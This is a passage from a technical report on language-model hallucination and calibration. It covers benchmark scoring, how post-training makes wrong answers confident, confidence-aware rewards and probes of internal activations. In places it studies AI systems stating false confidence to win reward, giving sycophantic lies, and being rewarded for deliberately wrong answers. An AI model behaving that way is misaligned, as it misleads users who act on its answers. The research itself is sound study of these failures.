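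Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of one point, Fable 5.2 wins by definition. With a penalty of three, its score falls to $79 - 3 \times 12 = 43$, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat it if its accuracy were above 49%. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the instructions mentioned the three-point penalty, and an open-rubric test would show whether it does. For an insurer whose customers act on every answer, the Gemini models' caution may matter more than Fable's extra knowledge, but a researcher who checks every answer anyway would probably prefer Fable.

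The questions are harder than most that customers ask, because Artificial Analysis selected them to challenge the best models. A model that gives 12 wrong answers per 100 on this test would probably give far fewer to questions about household insurance. The test also excludes search, which most assistants can now use.

### Knowledge and caution

Accuracy on such a test depends mainly on how many facts a model has learned, and larger models usually learn more. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models whose parameters are public. The hallucination rate depends on what a model does with the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A program that always said "I don't know" would have a rate of zero, and a small model can also do well. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, at 8%. Artificial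 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, at 1%.

Knowledge and guessing can also rise together. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the first version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. In every 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its overall score did not change. A ranking by accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. In contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 on the overall score, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

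A model's hallucination rate rises when it replaces an abstention with a right answer, because its wrong answers then make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. If Fable 5.2 got one more question right out of its 9 abstentions and partial answers, its rate would go from 12 in 21 (57%) to 12 in 20 (60%). The rate now counts towards a major index from Artificial Analysis, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would therefore lower Fable 5.2's combined points for the two from $7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04$ to $8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0$. The net score doesn't have this problem, since a right answer always adds a point.

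Google's results also bear on whether scoring causes guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for the two Gemini 2.5 models before it. The Gemini 4 models' rate of 4% comes from a revised set of questions, but the revision can hardly explain so large a difference. Most major tests still gave no credit for abstaining when Google made this change, so the incentive to guess is not strong enough to determine how a model behaves. On the other hand, the change came after a prominent evaluator had begun to publish hallucination rates, which fits the idea that developers respond to what evaluators measure. The figures don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that a developer can train a capable model to abstain on nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

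## How post-training makes wrong answers more confident

The Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rates show that a developer can train a model to be cautious. But most of the open models that researchers have compared before and after post-training gave higher probabilities to their answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

Post-training makes wrong answers more confident partly because it changes the training goal. Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

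### Matching frequencies and maximising reward

Suppose the insurer's language model approves a certain kind of leak claim with probability 0.6 and refuses it with probability 0.4, because its training text had the same split. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match that split, so more training on similar text would not change them.

The insurer now has its staff rate the model's letters. Approvals get an average reward of $r_1$ and refusals $r_2$. If the model approves with probability $q$, its average reward is

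$$q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2$$

The average reward is a straight line in $q$, the probability of approving, so it is highest at one end. If approvals score even slightly better than refusals on average, the best policy is to approve every time, even when raters disagree. For example, if 60% of raters give a point only to approvals and 40% only to refusals, approving earns 0.6 on average and refusing earns 0.4, so the best value of $q$ is still 1.

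Reward maximisation removes uncertainty from a model's probabilities as well as its output, whereas the cut-off in the insurer's classifier removed it only from the output. Ni and colleagues suspected that something like this was why reasoning models predicted human disagreement poorly.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers usually limit this effect by subtracting a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ its probability after training, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

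$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best probabilities by setting the slope for each answer to zero while keeping the total at one:

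$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used method of post-training, derives the same result by a different route.

In the insurer's case, suppose approvals have a reward of 1, refusals a reward of 0, and the penalty weight is 0.2. Multiplying the approval's 0.6 by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5 \approx 148.4$ gives 89.0, while the refusal's 0.4 is unchanged. The new probability of approval is $89.0/(89.0 + 0.4)$, or about 99.6%. If the raters had preferred refusals, the probability of refusal would have risen from 40% to 99.0%, so the favoured answer becomes nearly certain whether or not it is correct.

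Only the ratio of the reward difference to the penalty weight matters. The table shows the probability of approval for two differences, including the 0.2 that results when raters split 60 to 40.

| Penalty weight | Reward difference of 1 | Reward difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 64.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 69.1% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 80.3% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |

If both answers had exactly the same reward, the split would stay at 60 to 40 under any penalty. The penalty therefore preserves doubt only when the answers earn the same reward or the penalty's weight is large. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure to concentrate comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

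Real networks may concentrate their probability on fewer answers than the formula predicts. When several answers are equally right, the formula keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network can more easily learn, token by token, to put nearly all its probability on one right answer than to reproduce the whole spread. A small penalty weight would therefore push the network towards very few outputs, though this is a qualitative prediction.

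The formula also treats each question separately and applies only to questions that receive rewards. But a network uses the same parameters for every question, so a tendency to concentrate on one answer can spread to questions about facts the model never learned. Measuring how far it spreads requires experiments.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

People can't rate the millions of answers a model writes during training. Developers therefore have people compare a smaller number of answer pairs, and train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

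Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confidence itself. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer. In one version, each pair was two copies of the same answer, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. In another version, the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one. The reward models then rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

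A language model trained on such rewards can get a higher reward by stating high confidence every time. Consistent with this, Leng and colleagues found that models answering a set of common-sense questions gave a range of confidence scores from 0 to 10 before training on human preferences, but mostly high scores afterward. The test used numbers, so it doesn't show that reward models also give higher scores to confident wording such as "certainly", although this seems likely if human raters prefer it.

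Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further, on preferred answers where the high score should win and rejected answers where the low score should win. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It strips the stated confidence $s$ from the answer, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

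$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer that scores 0.3 above the average with a confidence of 0.9 gains $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. One that scores 0.3 below the average at the same confidence loses that amount, so high confidence helps only when the answer is better than usual. Both corrections lowered the calibration error in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and accuracy was about the same as after standard training or higher. In one test on school mathematics problems, the first correction lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. Both corrections still rely on the reward model's scores to determine which answers are better than usual, so a persuasive falsehood stated with high confidence could still be rewarded.

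### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 charts the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, before and after post-training. Confidence nearly matched accuracy at every level before post-training but clearly differed from it afterward. Newer open models show the same change.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the researchers read confidence directly from the probabilities of the four options. The average expected calibration error was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the post-trained ones. Adding the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, raised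 the post-trained models' error to 0.220. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points from post-training and 1.1 from the format, but confidence rose by much more.

The size of the effect varied widely. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and in Gemma 3 with 4 billion, it rose from 0.062 to 0.421. In all three model families, the larger model changed less than the smaller one. Commercial models, which are larger still, might therefore be affected less, but their developers also use different post-training.

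Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model the same answers, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how confident it was in them. When asked for a percentage, models reported confidence an average of 18 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn. Moving an answer to the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

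In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) attribute the loss of calibration to the switch from likelihood training, which uses log loss, to reward maximisation. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any answer that scores better than average, and repeated rounds can turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty. They apply the same argument to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers and has no term that matches those probabilities to how often each answer occurs.

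To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. For tasks with fixed options, confidence was the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks. AUROC is the usual name for the measure introduced earlier of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

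| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Likelihood training | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The results support only part of the theory. Likelihood training greatly improved calibration, but reinforcement learning and DPO also lowered the expected calibration error, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy. Because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, the experiment shows that likelihood training can repair calibration, but not that reward maximisation damaged it. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, which gave the models direct practice at part of the test.

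The repaired confidence was more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that does so whenever the model's confidence falls below a chosen level. With the starting model, raising that level from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of trivia questions it looked up only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After likelihood training, the same increase raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

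### The Alignment Paradox

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the wrong answers that models were nearly certain of, a number that an average gap doesn't show. They tested five pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions: 12,509 about people, places and works listed in Wikidata and 9,758 from a trivia collection. Software compared each model's most likely answer with all the known names for the right one.

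They measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which doesn't automatically shrink as answers get longer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 but the geometric mean is 0.71. The table shows the number of wrong answers with a geometric mean of at least 0.95.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
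|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 0.066 | 0.371 |

The base models made thousands of mistakes, but almost none at this level of confidence. After post-training, Mistral-7B's wrong answers rose by about a fifth, from 10,622 to 12,971, while its confident wrong answers rose fourteenfold. Confident right answers also became more common. In Llama-3.1-8B, they more than tripled, from 1,406 to 4,996. A later section covers what share of confident answers are wrong.

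The post-trained Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a probability of 0.992. Qwen3-8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France (0.989) and gave Saskatoon, rather than Regina, as the capital of Saskatchewan (0.987). In the Wikidata questions, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and judged 493 to be real factual mistakes, so faulty matching by the software can't explain the increase.

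Even after post-training, most wrong answers had a probability below 0.95, including about 89% of Mistral-7B's and 84% of Qwen3-14B's. The study's results on accuracy conflict. In its main counts, post-training lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in every pair, but in a separate breakdown by question set, accuracy rose. Confident errors increased in both.

The questions call for answers of a few words, such as names, which leave little room for different wordings. A model writing a long letter would spread probability over many phrasings, so 0.95 would mean something different. The study also provides little evidence about the largest models. Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B, though its relative increase was smaller.

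### The chat format and the stages of training

Base models receive plain text, while post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format. Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models plain prompts to separate the effect of the format from that of the changed parameters. The counts differ from those in the main table because these tests used different conditions.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
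|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With plain prompts, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the effect, but their figures support this only partly. Dropping the chat format removed 49% of the increase in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the plain prompt lacked. In the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the format had much less effect, perhaps because choosing a letter leaves less room for a conversational style. In both studies, some overconfidence remained without the chat format.

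Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. Training on example conversations raised this to 258, DPO to 621, and reinforcement learning with checked answers to 852.

Most of the increase came from the stages that maximise preferences or rewards, as the theory predicts. But the fourfold rise in the first stage came from imitation, which should have preserved the probabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute this to log loss, which penalises a model for spreading its probability across several answers when each example records only one. Pretraining uses the same loss without this result, so the explanation must be incomplete. The examples may be responsible. If they nearly always give a short, definite answer, a model that imitates them learns to do the same for facts it doesn't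 know. There are also far fewer example conversations than pretraining documents, which makes them easier to memorise.

A second model, Zephyr, appeared to contradict this pattern. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training on conversations, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop came largely because the model had started to reply in longer, full sentences, where ordinary words such as "official" have many alternatives and so lower the mean probability. At a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors after the conversation training, compared with 1,341 for the base model.

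### The last few layers

A language model calculates its token scores in a stack of layers; Mistral-7B has 32. A technique called the logit lens converts the intermediate result of any layer into token scores, as if the calculation had ended there. Huang and colleagues used it to find where the confidence arises.

In the first 26 layers, the scores of the top two tokens differed by at most 0.3. In the last few layers, the gap grew to more than 4. After softmax, a gap of 0.3 makes the top token about 1.3 times as likely as the next one, and a gap of 4 makes it about 55 times as likely.

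Confident right answers followed almost the same course as confident wrong ones, so the late jump can't serve as a warning of error. The base model's few confident errors also showed the jump. Huang and colleagues had selected only answers that ended with a high probability, and such answers must develop a large gap somewhere. The finding therefore describes where confidence forms, while the counts in the main table show that post-training makes confident errors more common.

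In 46% of Mistral-7B's confident errors on the trivia questions, the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens. On the Wikidata questions, which cover more obscure facts, the figure was only 21%, and the token's median rank was 42. The model may suppress right answers it has learned for well-known facts, but it probably learned too little about obscure facts to have much to suppress.

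### Asking the same model again

A common check for hallucinations is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Huang and colleagues drew ten random samples for each confident error, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature divides the scores before softmax, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. At 0.7, 68.4% of the confident errors recurred in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1, about half recurred, but the replacements were mostly other wrong answers, and the right answer came up in only about one case in eight or nine.

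This is roughly what to expect when a wrong answer has a high probability. Sampling the model again draws from the same distribution, whereas a second clerk makes a separate judgement.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers disagree. It groups them by meaning and is higher when they are spread more evenly over the groups. Its AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer shows more disagreement than a random right one. This was 0.78 for base models, high enough to make disagreement a useful warning, but 0.51 for post-trained models, barely better than chance. Small differences in probability retained more information. Among Mistral-7B's answers with a probability above 0.95, the spread of the final token probabilities scored 0.69 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

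Other measures that leave the model's parameters unchanged did little better. Huang and colleagues tried five, including a second turn in which the model reviewed its answer. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Even when they gave Mistral-7B a passage containing the right answer, about three in ten of its confident errors remained.

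The low ceiling depends on the 97% requirement. Telling Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not know" when unsure eliminated 74.8% of its confident errors, but also 34.8% of its confident right answers. At those rates, the counts behind the main table would fall by about 1,320 errors and 1,790 right answers. The instruction does harm if the penalty for each error is one point, but helps considerably if it is three. An insurer whose wrong answers are expensive might well accept this trade-off.

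### A limit on the margin

Huang and colleagues then changed the training itself. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO measures how far training has moved the two apart:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

The loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Its slope with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. The slope's magnitude shrinks as the margin grows, from $0.5\beta$ when $\beta\Delta$ is 0 to $0.018\beta$ when it is 4. Even if the model has no information that favours either answer, training can still lower the loss by making its scores more extreme.

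The remedy replaces $\beta\Delta$ with a ceiling once the margin reaches it:

$$\min\bigl(\beta\Delta,\; M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}\bigr)$$

Above the ceiling the loss is constant, so that pair no longer affects training. $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and $\ln|V|$ is the maximum of $H$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. With the main settings ($M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$), the ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model puts all its probability on one token and 1.4 when it spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Training may therefore add less confidence where the starting model was less certain.

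Huang and colleagues compared standard DPO with the bounded version on a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through post-training, using 3,000 preference pairs. In a deliberate stress test of eight passes through the pairs, standard DPO produced 2,409 confident errors and the bounded version 1,559, which is 35.3% fewer. Accuracy was 43.8% with standard DPO and 47.6% with the bound. After a single pass, the bound reduced confident errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591.

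The bound mostly prevents further damage. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training with either method, and after eight passes, where the comparison most favored the bound, it made only 56 fewer than that. Its ECE also rose during bounded training, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.332 after eight. In Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO had not caused runaway margins, the bound made no real difference.

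### Paying for honest confidence

A reward can also score the confidence that a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a probability $q$ that the answer was right. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The usual reward is just $c$, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all. The squared term, known as the Brier score, takes points away for confident errors and for hesitant right answers. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

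$$p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last expression is highest when $q = p$, so the best policy is to state the true chance. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average of 0.36, stating 95% earns $0.36 - 0.35^2 \approx 0.24$, and stating 100% earns 0.20. Stating the true chance earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

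Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, an answer with an accurate stated confidence of 60% would earn an average of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns that rewards for calibration alone may encourage such deliberately wrong answers. Replacing the squared error with log loss causes the same problem, even with the correctness term. The average at 60% would be $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$, still below the 0 for a deliberate error at 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules with a bounded penalty, but the log loss penalty is unbounded.

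In this proof, "right" means matching the recorded answer. If the insurer used its southern office's decisions as the recorded answers, the model would get the highest reward by refusing valid leak claims and stating 97% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. The ECE here is based on the model's stated confidence.

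| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The usual reward did improve calibration on the task it trained for, where the ECE fell because accuracy rose. But the remaining ECE of 0.37 equaled the model's error rate, as it would if the model gave every answer 100% confidence. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Including the squared error in the reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

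The probabilities of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (AUROC 0.72), but their ECE was 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that a reasoning model usually reaches an answer while it reasons. By the time it writes the answer, the tokens are easy to predict from the text before them, and their probabilities no longer reflect the earlier uncertainty.

Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. When the researchers told the model trained with this reward not to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the same task rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its outputs were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

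The gains were smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the ECE was still high at 0.21. When the researchers sampled several contradictory answers to such questions, the confidence figures often added up to more than 100%. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A short round of training on example answers before the reinforcement learning reduced these errors to 0.08 and 0.18, but also lowered accuracy on the other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

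Later researchers have built on this reward. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state one confidence figure before reasoning and another afterwards, and uses the reward as a comparison method. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in how such training begins. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so a model that starts out nearly always stating 95% rarely tries 40% and can't learn when 40% would score better.

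One method adds a training stage with example answers whose confidence figures cover the whole range. Each figure combines how often the model gets the question right with whether that answer was right. On 16 tests of mathematics and general reasoning, adding this stage lowered calibration errors under five reinforcement learning methods, and accuracy stayed similar.

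## Signs of doubt inside a model and what it tells the user

Post-trained models tend to repeat their confident errors, so asking a question again is a poor way to catch them. But the model's internal calculation might still differ between wrong and right answers. If the insurer could detect that difference, it could flag the false 14-day deadline even when the answer sounded certain. If there is no difference, there is no internal sign of doubt to report, and better wording won't help.

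### Probes

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. To train one, researchers collect the activations behind thousands of answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the classifier to the labels. The simplest kind multiplies each activation $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and turns the sum into a probability:

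$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(b + w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model's own parameters stay the same, and users see the result only if a developer adds it to the product.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early test by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), which asks a model whether its own answer is true and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". This test uses the model's output and needs no probe. Later researchers also examined the model's activations.

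A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the activations at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, so the probe was detecting more than length.

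*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar prediction partway through an answer. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens, a probe on the activations scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Across different questions, though, at least one method that read only the visible text did at least as well as the activations. A probe can score well just by recognising difficult questions, which the insurer's staff could also do by reading them. But difficulty can't explain everything, because some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question.

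A successful probe doesn't prove that the activations contain anything the output lacks. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with output in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. Its probe was the difference between the average activations for right and for wrong answers on 50 labelled questions. For every model, on each of three multiple-choice knowledge tests, the probe scored below the best reading of the model's own output, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

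The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models. On it, the probe beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a version of the probe that used only the answers kept 96% of the accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the probe mostly detected whether the answer text was true, and that larger models' outputs come to match it. For ordinary factual questions, the insurer might therefore do as well with token probabilities, if its supplier provides them.

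### New kinds of question

The insurer would train a probe on questions whose answers it has checked and then use it on new ones. Several earlier studies found that probes get much worse when the questions change. One reason may be that probes learn shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers in the training set happen to be longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by measuring length, but it will fail wherever that pattern doesn't hold.

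Bhandari and colleagues designed labels that make such shortcuts useless. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to predict whether the added word was correct. Because every type of answer appeared equally often with each word, neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict the label by itself. The probes were small neural networks trained on 20,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They were then tested without further training on two other question collections, including PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. The table compares their AUROC with that of ordinary probes, which learned directly from right and wrong answers.

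| Model and type of probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, new labels | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary labels | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new labels | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, new labels | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary labels | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In two of the three models, the ordinary probes did better on the familiar collection and worse on the new ones, as expected if they had learned shortcuts. But the two types of probe also read the activations at different tokens, which may explain some of the difference. Even the better probes were weak on PopQA. In Gemma, when the activations were compressed to 16 dimensions, the probe kept 72% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA, but its score on PopQA was no longer distinguishable from guessing.

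*DRIFT* (2026) reports better results from a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Its detector used only the question and mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on collections it hadn't been trained on. Training it on all four collections together gave strong results on each.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model says something false to agree with the user. Probes trained on every type at once worked on all of them, so the failure came partly from what the earlier probes had learned. Post-training seems to have contributed too, since in base models probes carried over between ordinary and sycophantic falsehoods much better than in chat models.

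The insurer could probably build a useful probe from its own checked answers, but it could not be sure the probe would still work after it launched a new policy.

### "Can't answer" by default

Probes show that a signal exists, but not whether it affects the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced one such signal through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original's calculations with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on certain kinds of text, so a person can often label it, for example as "sports" or "unfamiliar name".

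They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of such a person. The calculation ran roughly as follows:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. They appear to be on by default for any user's question.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
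3. The word "sport" activates features that push towards naming a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

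The circuit fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned down those "known" features far enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

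In the Karpathy case, the model had a mechanism for withholding an answer, but recognising the name switched it off. The insurer's assistant could fail the same way if its training text often mentioned a popular policy but rarely gave the reporting deadline.

This account is based on asking one model about four people. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and that their published examples are successes. Some interventions had unexpected results. For example, switching on the "unfamiliar name" features for Jordan did not produce a refusal, and other effects appeared only at strengths far above normal. The circuit is probably part of a larger mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides some support from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, where it had already found separate signals for known and unknown subjects.

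### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence of the same weakness, testing two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 12,293 factual questions. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, and a model can use this association to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago or wrongly that he was born there. If both answers come from the same association, the activations may look the same.

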